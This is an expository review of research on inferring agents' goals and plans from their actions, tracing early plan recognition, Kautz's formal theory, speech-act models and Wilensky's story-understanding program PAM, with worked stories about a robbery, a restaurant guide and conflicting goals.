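# Inferring an agent's goals and plans from its actions: from early plan recognition to inverse reinforcement learning and intent inference

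## What has to be inferred, and what the observer must already know

Plan recognition is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve, and how, from the actions an observer has seen. The agent may be a person, a character in a story, a computer user or another program. In artificial intelligence, the observer is usually a program. Researchers in AI and psychology took up the problem in the 1970s, mostly to build programs that could follow a story or answer a question sensibly. Plan recognition has since been applied in help systems, tutoring software and military decision-making. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, describes an early help system called WIZARD, which watched people type commands on a VAX computer. When someone copied a file and then deleted the original, WIZARD suggested the rename command. To do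 this, it had to infer that the two commands together were a roundabout way of renaming the file.

Suppose a man picks up a shopping bag and walks to the supermarket. Walking is an action, something an observer can see him do. His goal is a state of affairs he wants to bring about, such as having food in the house. His plan is the set of steps by which he expects to achieve it: walk to the shop, choose the food, pay, and carry it home. Intention adds commitment. He probably knows that ordering the food by telephone would achieve the same goal, but he has not settled on that plan, so he does not intend it. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) makes the same distinction. Older work often uses these terms less strictly. For example, *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) explicitly treats "want" and "intend"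 as the same thing.

Freedman and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, write the problem as a triple, R = (KB, O, H). KB is the knowledge base, which contains everything the observer knows or assumes about the world and the agent. O is the sequence of observations. H is the set of hypotheses the observer must choose among. In plan recognition H usually holds whole plans or large tasks, while in goal recognition it holds only goals. The observations often have gaps because the observer missed an action, has no sensor for it, or is reading an account that mentions only the important events. Turning raw sensor readings into named actions, such as "he is walking", is a separate research field called activity recognition. Albrecht and Stone (2018) leave it out of their survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, and assume the observer has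 some way of doing it.

Most of the difficulty lies in KB. A visitor who didn't know what supermarkets are for could watch the man all afternoon and learn only that he entered a building with an empty bag and left with a full one. Schmidt's *Understanding Human Action* (1975) makes this point with Wittgenstein's lion, which people could not understand even if it talked, because they know nothing about how it lives.

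### One rule, read in two directions

Early AI programs held much of this knowledge as rules about actions. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) describes a format in which each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, effects, which hold afterwards, and a body, which gives the means, often as a list of smaller actions. For buying food, the preconditions are being at the shop and having money, the effects are having food and no longer having the money, and the body is taking the goods to the till and paying.

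Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, sets out the standard bookkeeping for preconditions and effects. A state S is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action a is applicable in S only if S satisfies all of its preconditions, and performing it produces a new state:

S′ = (S ∪ add(a)) − delete(a)

Here add(a) is the set of facts action a makes true, and delete(a) is the set it makes false. If S is {at the shop, has money}, buying food turns it into {at the shop, has food}. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state produced by the earlier ones, that ends in a state satisfying the goal.

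A planner uses these rules to work from a goal to actions. The man wants food, and buying it would give him food, so he adds buying to his plan. He has to be at the shop to buy anything, so being there becomes another goal, and he walks there to achieve it. The observer uses the rules in the opposite direction, working from actions to a goal. The observer sees the man walking to the shop and reasons that this will put him there, that being there would let him buy food, and that buying it would give him food, so perhaps he wants food.

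In *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, Wilensky (1981) made it a principle of his theory that the same knowledge should be used both to plan and to understand other people's actions. In his example, someone who wants to keep fit might take up jogging, and an observer who knows this can infer that someone who has taken up jogging may want to keep fit. Wilensky, who had already written the story-understanding program PAM, wanted such knowledge written as explicit statements that both a planner and an "understander" could consult. His reason was practical, since a program can act on knowledge buried in its planning procedures but cannot easily use it to explain what someone else is doing. He accepted, though, that planning and understanding are rather different processes.

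The table pairs some of Cohen and Perrault's rules for building plans with the backward versions that Perrault and Allen used to recognise plans.

| What the rule is about | From wanting to doing (planning) | From doing to wanting (recognition) |
|---|---|---|
| An action and its effect | The agent wants the effect, so it may choose the action | The agent is performing the action, so it may want the effect |
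| An action and its precondition | The agent wants to perform the action, so it needs the precondition | The agent wants the precondition, so it may want to perform the action |
| Finding out a fact | The agent's plan depends on whether P is true, so it finds out | The agent wants to know whether P is true, so it may want P to be true, or false |

Cohen and Perrault end their list of planning rules with a different kind of rule, which is that everyone expects everyone else to act this way. The right-hand column depends on this rule because an observer can infer an agent's goals from its actions only by assuming that the agent chose those actions by roughly these rules.

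### Why the backward reading is not a deduction

One action can serve many goals, so knowing that a goal leads to an action does not establish that someone who takes the action has that goal. Even if everyone who wants to keep fit jogs, a particular jogger may be training for a race, keeping a friend company, or obeying her doctor without caring much about fitness. In Schmidt's example, a person handing over a quarter might be buying, repaying or helping, and the interpretation depends on what else the observer has grounds to attribute to the person. Perrault and Allen say that none of their inference rules guarantees a valid conclusion.

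*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) shows which assumptions an observer needs to infer a plan from an action. Its example contains four complete activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank. If someone gets a gun, it does not logically follow that he is hunting, or even that he is either hunting or robbing a bank, because he might have another reason for getting the gun, or no reason at all. To reach the either/or conclusion, Kautz has to add a closed-world assumption that every such action is part of some larger activity and that the observer's list of larger activities is complete. Seeing more steps does not remove the difficulty, since a man who gets a gun and then goes to the bank may be cashing a cheque on his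 way to a hunting trip.

The observer could instead look for a plan that implies the observed action. This is the usual idea behind abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best explain it. Kautz shows why this is difficult with a case very like that of the man and his shopping bag. The agent walks to the A&P supermarket on Franklin Street. A plan to buy food at a supermarket implies that he will go to some supermarket, but not that he will go to that one, or that he will walk rather than drive. The observer therefore has to be free to add assumptions, such as "he is walking today", to make the plan fit. But without some limit on these assumptions, the observer could accept "he has a plan that consists of walking to the A&P on Franklin Street", which restates the action without explaining it.

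Schmidt noticed a further gap, between what an action makes possible and what the agent did it for. Suppose a person does one thing, which happens to enable a second, and then does the second. Saying that they did the first in order to do the second is a stronger claim, because it credits them with a belief held in advance. A person who walks through an unlocked door has not necessarily unlocked it for that purpose, and Schmidt remarked that if explanation ignored this difference "our jails would be much fuller". He therefore defined a plan as a set of beliefs that the observer attributes to the actor, which cannot be established just by showing that each action enables the next. Since observers cannot see beliefs, in his account they look for a coherent set of reasons for the attribution, counting the observed sequence as one reason and weighing other things they know for or against it.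 He considered this process neither deduction nor induction.

Backward rules can also require a lot of computation. Each rule concludes only that something may be true, and each conclusion can trigger further rules, so Kautz complains that a program that applies them freely produces staggering numbers of possible plans. Perrault and Allen controlled this with heuristics, rules of thumb that rated how plausible each outcome was. Kautz objected that the theory then didn't cover the decisions about which rule to apply next and when to stop, although these decisions were a good part of how the program recognised plans.

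### Whether the agent knows that someone is watching

How far an observer can trust an inference from actions to goals depends on the agent's attitude to the observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent doesn't know or doesn't care that it is being observed, like the man walking to the supermarket while someone watches from a window. In intended recognition, the agent wants the observer to understand and chooses its actions to help. Kautz credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1981).

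Conversation is the main case of intended recognition. Blaylock imagines a person asking a robot "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just glanced at a bare wrist, a good answer is "Yes, it's 4:30." If the person is arguing with a friend about which watches robots like to wear, a good answer is "Yes, it's a Rolex." If the robot is trapped in a burning room with MacGyver, the television hero who improvises gadgets, and MacGyver is already holding duct tape and a pencil, "Yes" is enough. Speakers can ask such short questions because they expect the hearer to infer the plan behind them. Communicating with someone also takes more than influencing them in a predictable way. Perrault and Allen borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a host throws a coin out of the window so that a greedy visitor will run out after it. The host has not told the visitor to leave, because the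 plan would work just as well if the visitor never recognized its purpose. When the host says "please leave" instead, the visitor's recognition of the host's intention is one of the steps in the plan.

In obstructed recognition, the agent tries to hide its plan or suggest a false one. Blaylock, citing Martha Pollack, calls such an agent an "actively non-cooperating" actor and adds that there was very little research on it in 2001. The agent can exploit the rules the observer uses to explain actions. For example, a burglar who knows that people assume runners are exercising can jog past a row of houses to study them. The more reliable that assumption is for ordinary joggers, the better it hides him.

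### Where the early work came from

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977) gave story-reading programs much of their vocabulary. A script is a stored chain of events for a common activity, such as eating at a restaurant (summarised in Murdock 1997). A reader who has the restaurant script can infer the ordering and the paying when the story mentions only the eating. Readers use plans and goals to understand behaviour that follows no script. Goals arise from themes, which are facts about a person such as a role, a relationship or a drive. Wilensky used themes in the planner he was building in 1981. The program acquires the goal of not being hungry when a measure of hunger reaches a certain point, and the goal of protecting its life when somebody threatens it. An observer can use the same themes to form expectations before the agent has done anything.

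The psychological line began at Rutgers University with the BELIEVER system. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented it as a theory of how human observers understand the actions of a single actor. That title fixed the name of the problem, although Schmidt and Sridharan had already used the phrase in *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm* (1977). In the experiments, as Blaylock describes them, people read about a series of actions and were asked at certain points to summarise what the actor was trying to do. Even when the evidence was quite ambiguous, they gave one hypothesis rather than a list. They made it vague if they lacked details ("John is getting something to eat") and replaced it when a later action contradicted it.

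BELIEVER imitated the readers by fitting each new action into an expected plan and revising the plan when the action didn't fit. Its designers never specified how it should choose among possible revisions, so the hardest part of what the readers did remained unexplained. Most later systems instead generated many hypotheses and discarded them as evidence came in.

Cohen, Perrault and Allen applied plan recognition to language, starting from the idea that saying something is an action, called a speech act. Cohen and Perrault represented requesting and informing as actions with preconditions and effects, like buying food, but their effects are mainly on what the speaker and hearer believe about each other. Perrault and Allen then used the backward rules to model the hearer. For example, when a customer asks "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?", the reply makes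 sense only if the clerk has both inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them.

They also nested the rules, so that a hearer could infer from a speaker's actions both what the speaker wants and what the speaker wants the hearer to recognise. This is how "Can you tell me the secret?" can be a request as well as a question about ability. Their program played an information clerk at a railway station, where inference is easier because nearly everyone who comes to the window wants one of a few things. Allen had studied transcripts of real exchanges at a Toronto station. In one, a passenger asks only when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk gives the gate as well as the time, presumably because someone who means to board will need both. According to Blaylock, the method handled only dialogues of a single utterance, and the number of possible interpretations made it unworkable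 in larger domains.

### What the designer of a recogniser has to decide

A program needs a source of plans to compare with the actions it observes. One source is a plan library, a stored collection of known plans, each linked to the goals it serves. The alternative is a planning domain, which describes only the available actions, with their preconditions and effects, so the program has to work out the plans itself. Pereira reports that recognisers with libraries are fast and accurate, but that writing the library is slow and takes a lot of expert knowledge. Kautz conceded that a library suits only stereotyped behaviour, which excludes improvised plans, but defended his choice of one by arguing that chaining preconditions and effects together can generate infinitely many plans.

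The observer also needs a set of candidate goals, and in much of the literature the designer supplies it as a list. Freedman and Zilberstein point out that it is then hard to define the case in which none of the hypotheses is right. A program that considers only "he wants food" and "he wants to use the cash machine" will keep dividing its confidence between them even while the man sits in the supermarket café with his sister. Themes are one way to generate goals without a fixed list. Inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, drops the list and estimates from behaviour a rule that scores states or actions by how much the agent values them.

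The observer must also decide how rational to assume the agent is. Maynard and colleagues rely on the principle of rationality, that people tend to act optimally to the best of their knowledge and motor skills. An action that would be wasteful for a given goal is then evidence against that goal, so a man who walks straight past the supermarket door was probably not going there. Applied too strictly, the principle fails for ordinary people, who forget things and take wrong turnings. Kautz restricts his theory to agents who carry out correct plans. According to Blaylock, Pollack's work treats an agent's plan as beliefs and intentions about a recipe, which lets the observer recognise a mistaken plan and see where the mistake lies. Albrecht and Stone describe a similar trade-off in models of other agents generally. If the observer assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same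 circumstances, its habits are much easier to learn, but the model can't account for mistakes or deliberate randomness.

Several explanations usually remain, and the designer has to choose how to rank them. Perrault and Allen used rules of thumb. Kautz preferred the explanation with the fewest separate activities, and others have assigned a penalty to each assumption or calculated probabilities. Kautz thought a major strength of probability was that it can account for how common a plan is before any actions are observed. His own logic cannot rank hunting above bank robbery, or the reverse, when the only observation is that someone has got a gun.

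## How PAM explained an action by searching stored plans and goals

Robert Wilensky wrote PAM, the Plan Applier Mechanism, as a doctoral student at Yale. It read short stories about people with goals and worked out why they acted as they did. His one-page conference paper, *PAM* (1977), introduced it as "a program that infers intentions". His thesis, *Understanding Goal-Based Stories* (1978), gives the full account, and he wrote a shorter one for Roger Schank and Christopher Riesbeck's textbook *Inside Computer Understanding* (1981).

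In one of PAM's stories, which is only two sentences long, Willa is hungry, picks up the Michelin guide and gets into her car. Most readers see at once that she is going to a restaurant, though the story doesn't mention a restaurant or a meal. PAM had to supply the reasons for her actions that the story leaves out.

PAM always explained an action by a plan, a plan by a goal, and a goal by either a theme, such as hunger or love, or a larger plan that required it. For example, Willa wants to know where a restaurant is because she plans to eat at one. PAM stopped searching for reasons when it reached a theme, so it did not need to explain why hungry people want to satisfy their hunger.

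### From a sentence to an event

PAM's rules worked on conceptual dependency, Schank's notation for meaning, rather than on English words, so a parser first translated each sentence into that notation. Conceptual dependency reduces the verbs of ordinary language to about a dozen basic acts. ATRANS is a transfer of possession, PTRANS is a change of place, and MTRANS is a transfer of information. "The owner gave John the money" becomes an ATRANS of the money from the owner to John, with the owner as the actor. "John took the money from the owner" becomes the same transfer, but with John as the actor. Buying becomes two ATRANS acts, in which the buyer receives the goods and the seller receives the money.

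This greatly reduced the number of rules PAM needed. A single rule about what someone can do after gaining possession of a thing covers giving, taking, buying and finding, however the narrator describes them. This approach also made every later step depend on the parser. If the parser picked the wrong sense of a word, PAM would search for reasons for an event that wasn't in the story.

The representation of an event includes a purpose only if the sentence states one. For "He got a gun," it records just that he obtained a gun, so PAM had to search its stored plans and goals to find out what he wanted it for.

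### The order of the search

To explain each new event, PAM first used what it had already inferred about the character. It searched the rest of its knowledge only if that failed.

1. Check whether the event fits a plan already inferred for the character. If it does, add it to that plan.
2. If it does not, check whether the event could begin a plan for a goal the character is already known to have. If it could, infer that plan.
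3. If neither check succeeds, work upwards from the event. Find a plan it could belong to, a goal that plan could serve, and a theme or larger plan that would account for the goal.

The first sentence of Willa's story provides the theme of hunger and, with it, the goal of not being hungry. Picking up a restaurant guide doesn't directly satisfy hunger, so PAM had to build a chain between the two. Someone who picks up a guide may intend to read it. Reading it would tell Willa where a restaurant is, so she could go there, eat, and satisfy her hunger. Not being hungry is already Willa's goal, so the chain is complete.

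The next event, getting into a car, is much easier to explain. It is a way of going somewhere, and the chain already includes going to a restaurant, so PAM could attach the event there without tracing it back to hunger. Explaining one event therefore reduces the work needed to explain later ones, provided the first explanation was right.

For these steps, PAM used some rules that led from an action to a plan that might contain it, some that led from a plan to a goal it might serve, and others that led from a theme or a situation to a goal. In another of PAM's stories, a dragon carries off Mary, whom John loves, and John rides out and kills it. John's goal of saving her isn't stated, but PAM infers it from a rule that people want to protect those they love. Killing the dragon is then a plan for achieving that goal.

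Once PAM had attributed a goal to a character, it could also predict that the character would try one of the plans stored under that goal. Schank and Abelson had listed such plans for getting something that belongs to someone else. A person can ask for it, give the owner a reason to part with it, offer something in return, or threaten the owner. If persuasion is hopeless, the person can overpower the owner or steal the thing.

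### The robbery, line by line

PAM's best-known story is about a man who wants money, gets a gun and walks into a liquor store. He tells the owner he wants some money, the owner gives it to him, and he leaves. The words "rob" and "threaten" do not appear in the story.

The story opens by stating outright that John wants money, so PAM only had to record this goal and predict that John would act on some plan for achieving it. He might ask a friend, sell his car or rob a bank, and nothing in the story so far makes one plan more likely than the others.

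John then gets a gun. PAM had not yet inferred a plan for him that could explain this, but it did have his goal. Having a gun is a precondition for threatening someone with it, and a threat is one of the stored ways of getting money from its owner, so PAM inferred that John was planning a robbery. The man in Kautz's example also gets a gun, but he might equally well be going hunting. John's story has already established that he wants money, which hunting would not get him.

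Next, John walks into a liquor store. To threaten someone, he has to be near a person who has what he wants, and a shop owner has money, so the event fits the robbery. PAM checked the plan it had already inferred first, and because the event fitted, it did not need to consider that people usually enter liquor stores to buy a bottle.

John then tells the owner that he wants some money. Taken literally, this is an MTRANS that informs the owner of a desire, and a beggar might say the same words. As a step in a robbery, it is a demand backed by the threat of the gun. PAM's retelling of the story shows that the program inferred this threat, because in that version John says he will shoot the owner unless he hands over the money.

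When the owner gives John the money, John's plan succeeds, but the owner's action also needs an explanation. The threat gives the owner the goal of not getting hurt, and handing over the money is his plan for achieving it. The action that completes John's robbery is therefore also the owner's whole plan to protect himself. John's departure needs little further explanation, because a robber who has the money will want to get away.

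PAM ended with a network that linked each event to a plan and each plan to a goal. To answer a "why" question, it started from the event in the question and moved up one link.

| Question | Link that PAM followed | Answer, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Why did John get a gun? | From the event to the plan it belongs to | He wanted to rob the liquor store |
| Why did John threaten the shopkeeper? | From the plan to its goal | He needed money |
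| Why did the shopkeeper give John the money? | From the event to the goal that the threat created | He did not want to get hurt |

PAM could also retell the story from one character's point of view. John's version starts with his need for money, then moves to the gun. The owner did not see John get the gun, so his version starts with him minding his store when a man comes in. He explains his behaviour by saying he did not want to get hurt. To produce both accounts from one text, a program has to keep track of whose goal each action serves, which a chronological list of events does not include.

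### Why a script was not enough

SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, came from the same Yale laboratory and understood a story by matching it against a script. Schank and Riesbeck's textbook includes a miniature version, McSAM. In its short shopping script, the shopper goes to the store, picks up an item, becomes its owner, pays the store and leaves. A mention of a store is enough for the program to select this script. As with the restaurant script, the program can then fill in the payment if the story leaves it out.

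John's story would call up the same script, since he goes into a store. The program would treat him as the shopper, and the script would fail when the store gave him money, because it has no such event. Adding a script for armed robbery would solve this, but a story in which a boy threatens to break another boy's arm to get his bicycle would need yet another script. PAM could use one piece of knowledge about threats for both stories, because it stored what a threat achieves as well as where threats usually occur.

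Scripts have an advantage where behaviour follows custom. Someone reading about a restaurant does not have to infer why the waiter brings a menu before the food. Reconstructing every such step from preconditions and goals would take a lot of computation, and hardly anyone remembers the reasons for many customs. Schank and Abelson meant scripts and plans to work together, with a script serving as a ready-made plan. Willa's chain, for instance, ends with eating at a restaurant, and the restaurant script can explain what happens once she arrives. No script exists for the earlier events, which are the hard part of her story.

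Domeshek (1988), in *Understanding Stories in their Social Context*, describes story understanding as having progressed from script-like stories to simple plan-based sequences, and then to stories in which several people's goals and plans interact. PAM mostly belongs to the second stage, although Wilensky's thesis also dealt with conflicting goals.

### What the demonstrations covered

Wilensky published a handful of worked stories, most two to six sentences long, for which PAM answered questions and produced summaries and retellings. In the bicycle story, John asks Bill for his bicycle and Bill refuses. John offers him five dollars, and Bill refuses again. Then John threatens to break Bill's arm, and Bill gives him the bicycle. PAM could recognise the three exchanges as successive attempts at the same goal because it stored asking, bargaining and threatening as plans for getting something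 from its owner. A program without a notion of goals would treat them as unrelated. PAM could also use Bill's refusals to explain why John moved on to another plan.

These results show that the method could connect events when the text left out the connection, but not how often it would succeed. Wilensky gave no score for PAM on stories by other writers, and researchers were not yet expected to report one for this kind of work. The same person chose the stories and wrote the rules, so nobody can tell from the transcripts how many of the rules would have helped with a new story.

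Later researchers did test their models of story understanding on people. Niehaus (2009), in *Cognitive Models of Discourse Comprehension for Narrative Generation*, discusses PAM and SAM as computational models of inference and reports three experiments on a model of how readers follow a story. In one, people read sentences faster when the model rated them as more closely related. He complained that psychological theories of reading are often too imprecise to run on a computer. Wilensky specified PAM precisely enough to run, but without reading times or error rates there was little to compare with human readers' behavior.

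The textbook also contains McPAM, a version of PAM small enough for a student to read and run, written like the other miniatures in the programming language Lisp. It takes events already coded in conceptual dependency and keeps PAM's central process, which explains each event from stored rules. A separate miniature handles parsing. Such programs let readers see in detail what the full systems did, and people continued to use them for this long afterwards. In *MICRO-TALESPIN*, Sack (1992) translated the book's miniature story generator into a newer form of Lisp, calling this a "literature review exercise". A miniature shows how an algorithm works on its own examples, but not whether the larger program would cope with a wider range of stories.

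### Where the method gives way

Every connection PAM made depended on a rule someone had written. Without a rule linking restaurant guides to finding restaurants, PAM could not have explained Willa's first action, however much else it contained about food. Knowing when there are enough rules is also hard. Domeshek observed that the range of possible goals is nearly unlimited, and that the path from a reported fact to a goal can be arbitrarily indirect. He wrote that, with enough ingenuity, nearly any fact can be shown to affect nearly any goal.

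This makes ruling out explanations as important as finding them. The chain from picking up the guide to satisfying hunger has five steps after the first action: reading, knowing, going, eating and no longer being hungry. If each step offered five possibilities, an exhaustive search would have to consider 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 chains. Doubling the number of plans and goals, so that each step offered ten possibilities, would increase the total to 100,000. A program with more knowledge can therefore take much longer to interpret the same two sentences.

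In his Yale thesis, *Integrated Processing in Planning and Understanding*, Birnbaum (1986) argued that programs for understanding plans had not solved this problem. Such a program must often decide which inference to pursue, and he thought most programs decided arbitrarily because they could not use the information that would have settled the choice. Arbitrary decisions are usually wrong. A program can backtrack from its mistakes, but this becomes hopelessly slow as the possibilities multiply. Alternatively, the programmer can give it only the choices that the example needs, so that it hardly has to search. Birnbaum said this second approach produces models that work "only on one or, at the most, two examples".

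Birnbaum was criticizing plan understanders in general, and PAM's search order answers part of his criticism. He thought that if a goal already attributed to someone explains what they have just done, a program has little reason to hypothesize other goals. PAM followed this principle by trying known plans and goals before new ones. However, the principle does not help with the first action of a character whose goals are unknown, where the rules the program was given could determine the answer in advance. PAM's published stories often avoid this difficulty by stating a goal or a theme in the first sentence, such as that Willa is hungry, that John wants money or, in another story, that John wants a bicycle.

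Domeshek instead predicted goals from the characters' social relationships. His program ABBY gave advice on romantic problems, so it mattered whether two characters were married, related or just going out together. Each relationship brings expectations about what the people in it want from each other. In his example, a hungry child begs in the street and gets something to eat. A rule that hungry people want food would treat the child's goal as achieved. But the child also wanted to be fed by its parents, and that goal has failed, which might explain a grudge later in the story. Relationships narrow the search and make goals more exact, but somebody still has to write down what each relationship implies. ABBY also had no parser, and Domeshek gave it his stories already coded, so it was not a full test of reading.

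PAM kept the first explanation that connected an event to a goal, which causes another problem. Suppose John wants money, gets his grandfather's old pistol from the attic and walks into a liquor store whose owner collects antique guns. He tells the owner he wants some money, the owner gives it to him, and he leaves the pistol on the counter. Until he leaves the pistol, the events PAM would represent are almost the same as in the robbery. PAM would already have inferred a threat when John got the gun. That inference would make the later sentences easy to explain, but it would also spread the error, because PAM would use the threat to interpret John's request and to infer that the owner feared being hurt. To correct the mistake, PAM would have to withdraw all of these inferences together and replace them with a sale.

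PAM did not mark which of its inferences were safe and which were guesses. It gave the same answer, that John got a gun to rob the store, whether the story had ruled out every other reason or just hadn't mentioned one. A person asked the same question halfway through the story might answer "probably to rob somebody", and would be less surprised if the story later gave a different reason. Later methods assigned probabilities to explanations and considered several at once.

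Some of these weaknesses are harder to see when the input is a story. A narrator who mentions a gun usually has a reason for doing so and wants the reader to find it, so understanding a story is closer to intended recognition than to watching someone who doesn't know they are being observed. Most events reported in a short story can be expected to have an explanation that bears on the plot. A security camera would also record John scratching his ear and stopping to tie his shoe. A program that looked for a plan behind every event would waste a lot of computation on these actions or find plans that didn't exist.

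Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, point to a more basic limit on stored plans. From the age of 18 months, humans can infer what someone was trying to do even when the person fails. They argue that recognisers that match actions against a library of plans cannot account for recognising failed sequences or novel actions. This is a little too sweeping for PAM, which could make sense of John's first two failed attempts in the bicycle story because it had a goal for him and a rule for each attempt. The objection holds when an agent does something that no rule covers. If John had tried to get the bicycle by letting Bill win at cards every night for a week, PAM would have needed a stored link between losing at cards and gaining a favour.

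### What Wilensky changed at Berkeley

After moving to the University of California at Berkeley, Wilensky started work on a new version of PAM. *The PANDORA Project*, a journalist's account of his research group, calls this version PAMELA and says it could work out what had happened in a story typed into it. The group was building it alongside PANDORA, a program that made its own plans.

By 1981, Wilensky had come to think that finding a plan for a single everyday goal is fairly simple, and mostly requires applying a large amount of knowledge about the world in a straightforward way. He thought the real difficulty was how goals interact, since most situations involve several at once. Birnbaum, however, thought that even choosing a single inference was an unsolved problem. Willa's story partly supports Birnbaum, because the possible chains multiply even though she has only one goal.

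The new PAM and PANDORA shared planning knowledge that included ways of handling conflicts between goals. Wilensky now treated these conflicts as planning problems in their own right, an approach he called meta-planning. His 1981 article does not describe the new PAM's internal structure, but it describes PANDORA's in some detail, and parts of that structure are directly relevant to how a reader infers goals.

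Most planning programs were given their goals as problems to solve. PANDORA had a goal detector, which was meant to determine when the program should adopt a new goal. It could do this by projection, which means simulating what is about to happen in a hypothetical model of the world and checking whether the result is undesirable. In Wilensky's example, a boulder is rolling down a mountain. If its projected path crosses the planner's, the planner should adopt the goal of protecting itself. A reader could apply the same reasoning to a character in a story. The liquor store owner wants to avoid being shot because he can foresee what will happen if he refuses, and a program that could simulate the refusal would not need a special rule about guns and shopkeepers to infer that goal.

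Projection therefore reduces the number of rules about goals, but it requires the program to predict how events unfold, such as where boulders roll and what armed men do when someone refuses them. Wilensky acknowledged that simulating possible worlds raises difficult logical problems, and said he avoided them by limiting each hypothetical world to the changes the planner thinks of while constructing its plan. That limit suits a planner better than a reader, who has to work out which consequences another person had in mind.

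PANDORA first proposed the most specific plan it had for a goal and moved on to more general ones if that plan failed. It simulated each proposal, and a component called the Revisor could edit the plan or remove parts of it before the program acted. Simulation helps a planner that has committed to a plan too early, because a simulated disaster shows that something is wrong with the plan. It would not help a reader who infers from the antique pistol that John plans an armed robbery, because robbery is a workable way for him to get money and simulating it would reveal no fault. Only the later sentence about the pistol on the counter shows that robbery was never his plan.

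## When goals oppose, overlap or absorb one another

In a story from Wilensky's 1981 article, John is on his way out to pick up the newspaper when he notices that it is raining. He looks for his raincoat, cannot find it, and gets his dog Fido to fetch the paper. Wanting the paper explains why somebody has to go outside, but not why John looked for a raincoat or sent the dog. To explain those actions, an observer has to infer that John also wants to stay dry and recognize that his usual way of getting the paper would defeat that goal.

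PAM's basic search went from an action to a plan and from the plan to a goal. A programmer could have added a rule that people send dogs for newspapers when it rains, but that rule would not have helped PAM understand a story about a man who feels ill and phones his boss to postpone a meeting. In both cases, the man has two goals that conflict, and he acts to deal with this. Wilensky tried to describe how goals affect one another in general, so that the same knowledge would cover both cases.

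### Five relations between goals

Auxier, in *Meta-Planning*, a summary of Wilensky's 1980 article of that name, lists five relations.

| Relation | Whose goals | Effect | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | One agent's | They hinder each other | Mary is very hungry but is trying to lose weight |
| Goal competition | Different agents' | They hinder each other | John and Bill both want Mary's attention at a party |
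| Goal overlap | One agent's | They help each other | A man needs nails and a hammer, and the hardware store sells both |
| Goal concord | Different agents' | They help each other | Two neighbours want a fallen tree off their lane and saw it up together |
| Goal subsumption | Usually one agent's | A lasting state makes a recurring goal easier to satisfy | John feels lonely every evening and decides to get married |

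Each of these relations between goals lets an observer explain something that a single goal can't. Hunger alone doesn't explain why Mary takes a diet pill, but the action makes sense if she also wants to lose weight. A man sawing up a tree outside his neighbour's gate seems to be doing a favour until the observer learns that he has to drive down the same lane.

Overlap between goals can affect how an agent carries out a plan as well as which plan it chooses. Wilensky pointed out that someone buying a few things at the hardware store might walk, but would do better to drive if the list were long enough. An observer who knew about only one item, such as nails, would find the car excessive. Wilensky wrote that some planning programs of the time could remove redundant steps from a plan, but they generally couldn't detect that two unrelated goals called for the same trip.

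### A lasting state that serves a recurring goal

Some actions make sense only if the agent expects to use their result many times. Suppose a man pays £120 for a monthly rail pass when a single journey costs £5. The purchase makes sense if he expects to travel more than 24 times in the month. He has a recurring goal, and each time he would otherwise have to buy a ticket to meet the same precondition. The pass keeps that precondition satisfied for the whole month. Wilensky called this goal subsumption, and his main examples, in *Why John Married Mary* (1978) and in his thesis, concern marriage.

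Quinn (1981), in *Marriage is a Do-It-Yourself Project*, quotes several of these stories. In one, John is tired of going to the local singles' bar and decides to get married. The story doesn't say how the two are connected. Wilensky connected them by assuming that marriage obliges partners to have sex with each other and to live together. Having sex requires a willing partner, and marriage provides one every time the goal returns. Living together likewise meets a precondition for having company whenever that goal returns. The reader can therefore see why John would replace repeated evenings at the bar with one lasting commitment.

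In another of the stories, the character's actions would look self-defeating without this knowledge. Mary is tired of working for a living, so she quits her job and gets married. Quitting removes the income she needs for food and rent, but it makes sense if she expects her husband to support her. The assumption that husbands support their wives was more widespread in the 1970s than it is now, and a program without it could not explain what she did.

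Subsumption also lets an observer explain what people do after the lasting state ends. The goals that state served remain, so the agent has to find separate plans for them again. Quinn quotes two stories from Schank and Abelson in which John's marriage to Mary breaks up. In one he starts going to singles' bars, and in the other he joins a chess club. The breakup explains both because, as Schank and Abelson noted, being married can serve several goals at once, including sex, company and having children. An observer who hears of the divorce can expect John to look for some replacement, and what he does is evidence about which of those goals he is now pursuing.

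An observer can also judge how far an agent has succeeded when he does not get exactly what he wanted. In *The Counterplanning Process*, Carbonell (1979) describes John, who wants to marry Susan but ends up living with her. Carbonell counts the goal as partially fulfilled because John has the companionship and most of the other things he wanted from marriage. He says the same of an ambitious salesman who becomes vice-president of his company instead of president. But a baseball team that leads until the last inning and then loses has not even partially fulfilled its goal, because there is no state between winning and losing.

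Quinn, an anthropologist, objected that all this describes a popular idea of marriage, not how marriages work. She was interviewing both partners in eleven marriages, for an average of 15 to 16 hours each. A husband she calls Alex remembered expecting marriage to solve "the problem of sex" and give him a companion, much as Wilensky's rule predicts. His later goals were connected, because they followed from his idea of marriage as two people becoming a couple. He told his wife that a couple is two people, not four, so she had to separate herself from her parents. He also thought a couple should be together, so he made long phone calls home every day when he travelled on business. An observer with a list of the needs that marriage satisfies would have trouble connecting the calls with the quarrel about her parents.

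Another husband, Jimmy, had heard all his life that marriage meant the end of freedom. Quinn offers a matching story in which Jimmy wants his freedom, so he decides not to get married. Most people can follow it, but a program that represents marriage only as a way of satisfying goals cannot.

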